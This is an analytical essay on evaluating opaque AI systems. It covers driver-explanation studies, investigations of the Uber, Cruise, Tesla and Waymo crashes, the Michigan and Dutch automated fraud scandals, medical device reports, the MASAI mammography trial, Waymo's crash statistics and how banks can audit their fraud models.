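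On a seven-point scale, passengers rated their safety at 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly all correct, and 3.86 when half were wrong. Anxiety rose from about 2.8 on the first two rides to 3.9 on the third.

The difference in how safe passengers felt with vague and specific explanations was not significant in either comparison. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations that hid errors made passengers feel less safe. Passengers apparently felt just as safe with a car that told them almost nothing as with one that was specific and nearly always right. A company that cared only about keeping passengers calm would have good reason to keep its explanations vague.

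That might be harmless in a driverless taxi, where the passenger can do little about a misidentified van, but it would be a bad choice for a car with a supervising driver. After the ride with many errors, one participant reported wanting to look at the buildings but feeling unable to, because they wanted to be sure the car was making the right decision. Such vigilance spoils the ride for a passenger, but it is the right response for a driver supervising a car that keeps making errors.

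The explanations here did not come from a driving network either. A model based on decision trees wrote the first drafts, with fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene as a backup. The researchers then edited the text and inserted the errors. ORION was wrong about the colour of red lights nearly half the time, so an error rate of 50% is not far-fetched.

Some earlier experiments did use real networks. Omeiza and colleagues mention studies that ran vision networks on driving videos and overlaid the results on the view ahead, for example by marking pedestrians and predicting where they would go. These overlays show people what a network has detected, but not why a car chose its path.

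### What to explain, and when

The content of an explanation also affects trust. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed simulated driving videos to 340 licensed drivers, including a group that received no explanation. The first of three levels of explanation named what the car had noticed, the second added what this meant for the car's behaviour, and the third added what could happen next. Trust was highest with the second level rather than the third, but so was mental workload.

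Unlike the other two experiments, this one has a comparison group. But people were filling in a survey after watching videos. Higher trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it, because a driver who trusts a car more may also watch the road less.

Avetisyan and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues that measured how well people drove. Before the car suddenly braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, drivers heard what it was doing, why, or both. Those who heard only what it was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why the car had braked. Those who heard both drove most safely but had the highest mental workload. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the drivers preferred to hear only the reason. As with doctors and fraud analysts, asking people what they liked would have led to the wrong choice.

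In several experiments that Avetisyan and colleagues cite, people trusted the car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it did so afterwards. A car can explain a planned lane change in advance, but if a child runs into the road, it may have no time to explain before it has to brake.

### Taking over the wheel

A supervising driver's main job is to take control in time when the car is about to make a mistake, and to leave it alone otherwise. Most of the experiments above could not measure how well people do this. Omeiza and colleagues did not allow passengers to take over, and Kaufman and colleagues only asked people what they would prefer to do.

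The hardest case is a silent failure, in which the car makes a mistake without warning the driver. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays meant to keep drivers aware of what is happening around the car. The choice of display significantly affected awareness, and drivers who were more aware took control with more time to spare. The link between awareness and timing is a correlation, however, and drivers who were paying more attention anyway might both score higher on awareness and react earlier.

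If a driving network fails because it hasn't detected a pedestrian, its explanation probably won't include the pedestrian. A display of everything the network has detected could still help, because an alert driver might notice that somebody is missing from it. But to compare the display with the road, the driver would have to look away from the road while the pedestrian is at risk.

When a car detects that it needs help, it can signal the driver to take over. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) compared simple alerts with requests that also carried information, using visual signals, vibration or both. When visual signals and vibration were combined, the simple alert produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres. Adding information slowed the first reaction and led to the gentlest manoeuvres. Drivers took much longer to take over when the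 instructions came only as a vibration pattern, perhaps because they had to work out what the unfamiliar pattern meant.

Whether the slower, smoother response is safer depends on how far away the danger is. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who spends an extra half-second understanding a message travels another 15 metres. With ten seconds' warning of a closed lane, a smoother manoeuvre is worth that delay. With two seconds' warning of a stopped lorry, it is probably better to sound a bare alarm and explain it later. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which drivers heard the reason only after they had taken over. The drivers' understanding of the car improved, and their trust in it did not fall.

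## Investigations after crashes and false accusations

After a crash or a false accusation, investigators may want a record of what the system detected and did, or an explanation of why it produced that result. In the best-documented crashes, investigators could find faults worth fixing from the record alone. In the worst false-accusation scandals, the models were fairly simple, and people suffered mainly because nobody told them what they had to respond to or listened when they responded.

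### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB is a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

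In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied, including a playback of what the sensors had registered. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour when its radar first picked the woman up:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | What the system did |
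|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept going |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still | Kept going |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
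| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The car hit her at 63 kilometres an hour. The operator had begun to steer two hundredths of a second earlier.

The system detected the woman in plenty of time. The fault came afterwards, when the software discarded her earlier positions each time her classification changed. A simple list of those positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. Without it, the software treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would soon travel along its lane like other traffic.

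Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, so when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software held off braking for one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

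At the start of that second, the car had 22 metres left in which to stop. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 metres per second squared, which is above Uber's limit but slightly below the 9 that police found the car could manage on that road. To stop in time, the brakes would also have had to take effect instantly, so the car might well have hit her anyway, but at a much lower speed.

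Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that, with its braking switched on and the sensors working perfectly, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

Investigators could work all this out because the system handled driving in stages and logged each stage's result. Camera images and steering commands alone would have shown that the car failed to brake, but not whether it had failed to detect the woman, mispredicted her path or delayed braking by design. Uber's repairs closely match the stages. The company made the software keep an object's history when its classification changes, let the car brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable, and left Volvo's safety systems on.

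The logs don't show why the classifier kept changing its answer. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This is the least satisfying part of its account, because the rule it describes in detail predicts where a pedestrian will go and applies only after the system has classified someone as a pedestrian. But Uber could make its repairs without knowing the cause, since keeping an object's history helps regardless of why the classification changes.

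The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and a camera pointed at the driver's seat showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. An explanation of the network would not have revealed any of these failures.

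### The Cruise taxi that drove on

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 30 kilometres an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then moved forward and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her, as IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reported. According to Carrier Management (2024), the system later failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her and got the taxi's own position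 wrong. It therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

The software had registered roughly a minor bump on the side of the car, and pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to that. The record therefore suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the information given to the rule that chose the manoeuvre, not in the rule itself. Engineers could address this without interpretability by keeping the car still after any collision with a person until someone has checked underneath. They would have to test the perception software to learn why it lost a person it had tracked correctly moments before.

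On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise said it had tried to show regulators the full 45-second video, but internet problems meant they saw only part of it, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). To learn about the dragging, the regulators needed the rest of the video rather than an explanation of a neural network.

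Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention General Motors' own. Cruise held the data and also chose and paid the people who interpreted it, though that does not make Exponent's timeline wrong.

### Asking Tesla for a timeline

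Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, describes FSD as an end-to-end network. Such a network need not separate detecting a pedestrian from planning a path, so it is less obvious what its log should contain.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has asked for a log much like Uber's anyway. In October 2025 it began to investigate reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that about 2.88 million vehicles have the system. In December, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of every relevant crash, starting 30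 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to cover:

- how FSD perceived and classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether this conflicted with its map;
- what movement it planned and which lane it was aiming for;
- what it showed the driver, and any warnings it gave;
- when the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

The agency also wanted Tesla's own assessment of the causes, and of whether an attentive driver could have stepped in.

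Producing incident data for investigators is slow. By mid-January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand just to find the relevant incidents, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to process about ten of those incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 complaints, crash reports and media reports NHTSA already had could alone take two months if each described a different incident.

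More is public about what NHTSA obtained in another FSD investigation, which covered nine crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. Tesla gave the agency material on its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, on later software updates and on individual crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concluded that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

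Tesla estimated that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. This is a kind of intervention test, but Tesla made the estimate itself. The company also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks Tesla may have under-reported them as a result.

In July, NHTSA went further in its next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking for annotated video, recreations of the driver's display and drawings of the path FSD had planned. For the software that detects poor visibility, it requested the detection logic, error counts, warning thresholds and size of the training data. It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and requested ten random examples of each condition that triggers the software.

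These requests come much closer to the question of why the system computed what it did. They are also sensible, because a shortage of glare in the training data would suggest both a cause and a remedy without anyone having to interpret the network's weights. But the answers would not establish why the software failed in one particular crash.

Unlike Uber's, the timelines may not record what the car used to plan its path. In Tempe, the planner used the classifications and predicted paths in the log, so they were part of the cause of the crash. An end-to-end network can report "red light" on one output while planning its path from other activity inside the network. Similarly, the driving model ORION wrote sentences whose meaning hardly affected its driving. If a Tesla registers a red light and drives through it, the record alone can't show whether the network ignored the light, assigned it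 to another lane or never used that output for planning.

To find out whether the light affected the path, investigators would need to rerun the scene with the light changed or removed. Elluswamy describes tools that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions and a simulator that generates realistic responses, so Tesla could presumably run such tests. An outside investigator would have to either rely on Tesla to run them or obtain the network and the simulator.

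The public gets much less information than the agency does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on federal crash filings so heavily redacted that it is unclear what an outsider can learn from them.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), video from the school and the car shows that the car was travelling at 27 kilometres an hour and braked. The board has not yet determined a cause. To judge whether the car should have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school, the board would need to know what the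 system had predicted about children its sensors could not yet detect.

Eleven days earlier, a Waymo in Austin had illegally passed a school bus with its red lights flashing. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the car had first stopped and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported that the worker's mistake then allowed the car to go. The message log is enough to explain nearly all of this failure, because the step in question was an exchange in English between the car and a person.

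A record of each incident is probably not enough to explain a recurring fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses and then passed them. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 to check whether the repair had worked, and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. A repair tests the company's account of the cause. If the violations continue, either that account was wrong or incomplete, or the engineers carried out the repair badly.

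### Michigan's automated fraud findings

No comparable public investigation has examined the role of a bank's neural network in a false accusation. The best-known cases come from government benefits programs, and neither of the two most often cited involved a deep network.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated mismatches as possible fraud. One of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January, lost their job and claimed benefits in February. The rule would turn the January pay into about $462 a week for 13 weeks, so the person would appear to have been working while claiming.

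MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If no answer came within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud with no human involvement. The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first heard of the accusation when their wages or refunds were taken, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

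In 2017, the agency published its review of 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 that involved a person. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

Anyone with access to the earnings rule could have understood it in a minute, so unreadable computation was not the problem. Secrecy was part of the problem, because claimants did not know the rule existed. But a claimant who received a letter that read "your employer reported wages for February" could have replied with a final payslip without knowing anything about the software. The agency needed to reach people, wait for their answers and have someone read them. The 44% error rate also shows that adding a human reviewer is not enough if the reviewer mostly confirms what the computer found.

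### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

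The lack of explanation did matter here. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the officials who checked a high-scoring application received no information about why it had scored highly. Some might have objected if they had seen "not a Dutch national" at the top of a list of reasons. But the regulator did not need an attribution to find the fault, because knowing which facts went into the model was enough.

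Much of the harm also came from decisions unrelated to the score. In one case, officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped its customers' benefits as a group. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. The authority also read the law strictly, so parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay everything, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and the government later found that more than nine in ten of the labels it reviewed were unjustified.

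Parents could appeal, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. Some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

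In both countries, people needed notice, a stated reason, a reviewer who could change the decision and an appeal that worked. A bank that freezes an account owes its customers the same, whatever model it uses. A deep network would still have made the investigations harder. A reviewer can find a bad earnings rule by reading it. If a network learned the same mistake from past decisions, or inferred nationality from other facts, someone would have to run tests to discover it.

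### Medical devices with too little on file

Investigations of medical AI are much harder to find. The FDA keeps a public database, MAUDE, of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers have to report these events, and the reports usually include a short description.

Researchers led by David Lyell at Macquarie University in Australia analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Harm had occurred in 16% of them. The most common contributor, in 82% of reports, was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% of the reports concerned how people had used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. A good record of inputs and use could therefore reveal most of the reported problems without an explanation of the network.

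Malfunction reports may reflect which failures people notice more than how often the devices fail. Somebody notices when a scanner produces a bad image, but a doctor who agreed with a network that overlooked a tumour has no reason to report a malfunction. When the cancer is found months later, people may not connect it with the software.

Even when a report exists, it often lacks the information needed to find a cause. A team at the American hospital group MedStar Health, led by Jessica Handley, read 429 reports on devices with AI and judged that the AI might have contributed to 108 of the events. Another 148 reports, over a third of the total, had too little information to tell whether AI had played any part. In 2025, a team led by Boris Babic concluded from a broader study of about 950 AI devices that the reporting system is inadequate for judging their safety.

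A useful report on a missed finding would need at least the image, the network's score, the alarm threshold, the software version and what the doctor saw and did. With that record, investigators could tell whether the network missed the disease, the doctor dismissed a correct warning, or the threshold prevented the warning from appearing.

But investigators would have less to examine than they did in Uber's case. A typical X-ray network goes from image to score in one step, so the log of a missed tumour might contain little more than "lung lesion: 4 out of 100", with no equivalent of the tracking history that Uber's system discarded. If the network kept missing similar tumours, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to look for the cause by testing it on altered images and new cases, as researchers did with the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays.

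## Trials and safety records of systems that explain little

When a network misses a tumour, the log may contain only a low score, and no current method can reliably explain why the score was low. Some philosophers and doctors think hospitals should ask for evidence that the network works instead of explanations. There is now a good deal of such evidence from breast screening and driving, but it is much stronger for common outcomes than for rare ones.

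### The case for testing instead of explaining

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used the history of medicine to argue that choosing a less accurate model because people can read it puts patients at risk, unless the patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about fifty years without being sure why it works. Convincing but false explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that this was false.

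London thinks a hospital should use even an accurate network only for the exact task on which someone has tested it, after a trial against ordinary care, and should keep checking it afterwards. On this view, no hospital should have used the pneumonia model described earlier to choose patients' care, because nobody had tested it for that.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. If a second program explains the first, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. They would base trust on reliability instead. A doctor can believe a network's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the network is a process that gives correct results most of the time. They accept four kinds of evidence for this:

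- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data;
- tests of whether its results depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- its history of successes and failures in use;
- the judgement of experts.

This is a good argument against believing a heat map that nobody has tested, but a weaker one against intervention tests. Someone who swaps the letter on an X-ray and runs the network again can see whether the output changes, without relying on a second program to explain the network.

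In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use. Their case, unlike London's, would be weaker if explanation methods improved.

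The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a network's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the patients and local habits, while an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. The COVID-19 networks described earlier lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions, and mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A good record in one hospital is therefore evidence about similar hospitals, but it is hard to say which hospitals are similar without some idea of what the network responds to.

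*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* raises the more practical objection that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, which alone gives designers a reason to make systems interpretable. An accurate network doesn't help if doctors ignore it, and in one experiment described earlier, dermatologists rejected most of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. But radiologists in Sweden worked with an opaque network for 20 months with good results.

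### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a network could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with the network or to the usual two readers.

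The network was Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial product that, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, analyses mammograms with convolutional networks. It rates each examination from 1 to 10, and the company calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations receive each rating. Two radiologists read each examination rated 10, and one read each of the others.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each group's screening found and describes what the radiologists saw. They could see the rating from the start. For ratings of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots and scored each from 1 to 98, but it hid these marks until the radiologist chose to display them. Radiologists were instructed to do so at the end of the reading. In one example, the mark was a red circle around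 a small mass, with a score of 84. The marks and scores showed radiologists where the suspicious spots were and how suspicious the network rated them, but not what it had detected there.

The final results came in January 2026, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines both reports:

| | With the network | Two radiologists |
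|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the network, which explains very little, found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

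The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers set out to show that the network would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the network, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, but doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, acknowledged that the trial was not designed to show superiority (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

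Screening with the network found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The next rounds of screening should help to show which of these outcomes is more common. Explaining the network's output would not help, because it wouldn't show how the tumours would have grown.

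The radiologists often overruled the network. They were told to recall any woman whose examination it ranked among the most suspicious 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. They may also have become better at using the network, which raised cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Chance could account for the rise, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned when to trust the network by seeing what follow-up examinations found in the women they recalled. If they are right, regular feedback taught the radiologists something that explanations have mostly failed to teach people in short experiments.

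The MASAI trial tested a package of ratings, marks and, for some women, a second reader. This is the right comparison for a hospital that plans to adopt the same package, but it can't show whether the marks helped, because no group's scans were read with the ratings alone.

Overall results can also improve while one group does worse. Screening with the network found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. This difference could easily be chance. If it isn't, women with this type of cancer were worse off even though the trial's overall figures improved. A smaller Spanish study also found fewer of these cancers with AI, but another study did not support the idea that the network rates them too low.

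Nobody can make even this rough check for ethnic groups, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women the programme serves have an immigrant background. The trial also used only one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women for further tests. A hospital with different machines or patients would have to run its own tests of the network.

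### Waymo's crash record

Nobody has assigned streets at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so the evidence on driving comes from comparing crash rates. Waymo publishes a regular comparison that now covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The first three rows below follow from the percentages and differences that the company reports:

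| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Three serious crashes is so few that Waymo may just have been lucky. But even a true average of eight or nine over this distance would be about 85% below the human rate.

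The human rate comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries in general, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the difference would still be roughly 74%, instead of 82%.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. They counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer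 (2026) reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Both comparisons, however, use crash reports that the operating companies file with the government.

The estimated reduction in crashes can depend heavily on the method, as in San Francisco. In Waymo's comparison, the city has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. In the IIHS study, it has the smallest reduction in crashes, at 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis are busiest, which may considerably raise the human crash rate used for comparison, whereas Teoh and colleagues used regional data on miles driven.

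The IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said that the present system for collecting data "isn't good enough" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Their record is therefore little evidence of how safe they would be on a snowy country road, or of how safe another company's cars are.

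Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the human average is too low a safety standard because it includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The draft United Nations rules described earlier set a harder standard, that a car be as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers.

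Injury rates can also miss a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's figures cover months in which its cars kept passing stopped school buses. These manoeuvres could have killed a child, but they could affect the comparison only if they caused a crash.

### How many miles would show a low death rate

Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. Suppose a driverless fleet has a constant rate of r fatal crashes per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

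P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, it has to drive so far that a fleet with the human rate would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through without a fatal crash. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 makes rn about 3, so

n = 3 / r = 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

The 300-million-mile requirement assumes no fatal crashes. After one, the fleet would need about 474 million miles in total, and after two, about 630 million. Even a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without one.

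Waymo's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, but even if none of its three most serious crashes had killed anyone, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the required distance. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. If human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on the streets Waymo uses, the required distance is longer.

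Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles for more common outcomes than for deaths. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. The evidence about serious injuries is therefore already strong, while the evidence about deaths alone is not.

The formula assumes that r stays the same, but a software update can change it. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz, and was adding about 17 million a month. At that pace, one version of the software would have to stay in use for nearly 18 months to reach 300 million miles. A company that withheld updates for that long to keep its statistics valid would leave known faults unfixed.

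Miles driven by the earlier version are still some evidence of the new version's safety if the two drive much alike. Most of the record probably still applies after an update that changes only where the car stops to let passengers out, but retraining a single end-to-end network could change how the car behaves almost anywhere. Engineers need to know what changed to judge how much of the old record still applies, and they can find out by, for example, running both versions on the same recorded scenes. Explanation methods could help them choose those scenes.

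Medicine has the same problem, and its trials are slower. Almost five years passed between the first woman's screening in MASAI and the final results. A hospital that buys Transpara now may well receive a newer version than the one the researchers tested.

### The honest payments a bank never sees

Banks get much faster feedback than hospitals. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent purchase, the bank can reverse the payment through a chargeback. A large bank handles enough chargebacks to notice within a few months if its neural network starts missing more fraud.

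But chargebacks come only from payments the bank approved. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payments, blocks 300 and later gets 50 chargebacks on the rest. Here are two possibilities:

| | Most blocked payments were fraud | Most blocked payments were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 250 | 50 |
| Honest payments blocked | 50 | 250 |
| Chargebacks | 50 | 50 |
| Share of fraud caught | 83% | 50% |

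The first network is far better, but both lead to the same chargebacks. Complaints from blocked customers would help distinguish the two, although many people just use another card instead of complaining. Chargebacks also contain errors, since some cardholders dispute purchases they made and others never notice a fraud.

The missing information can make a mistake permanent. If the network wrongly blocks nearly every payment to a certain kind of shop, the bank will have almost no records of honest purchases there. If the bank labels the blocked payments as fraud, the next network it trains will learn the same mistake. If it leaves them out, the next network will learn very little about those shops. The customers affected may be a small group, such as migrants who send money home, so the overall error rate would barely change.

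A bank can fix this by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. With 10 million payments and the same blocking rate, the network would block 30,000. If the bank approved one in a hundred of these and received chargebacks on 150 of the 300, it could estimate that about half of all the blocked payments were honest, give or take six percentage points. The test would let through 150 frauds. The bank could limit its losses by excluding the largest payments from the sample, but it would learn nothing about those. Texting customers to ask whether a payment is theirs is cheaper, though some honest customers will not answer.

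### Where a good record can replace a reason

For a hospital deciding whether to adopt Transpara, MASAI is better evidence than any explanation of the network, as long as the hospital's patients, machines and software are similar enough to those in the trial. MASAI showed that the trial's procedure found more cancers than having two radiologists read every examination, which even faithful heat maps could not have shown. A city deciding whether to allow Waymo's taxis is in a similar position. London's argument works well for decisions like these, which concern a whole population and a system tested under similar conditions.

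Trials and safety records are less useful for finding faults. Engineers can see from a rise in crashes or missed tumours that something is wrong, but they still have to work out what to repair. They may also need to look for faults too rare to have affected the record yet.

A good average record doesn't show whether the network got a particular person's case right. If a bank's network is right 99% of the time, a customer whose card it has blocked may still be one of the exceptions, and needs to know which fact to dispute.

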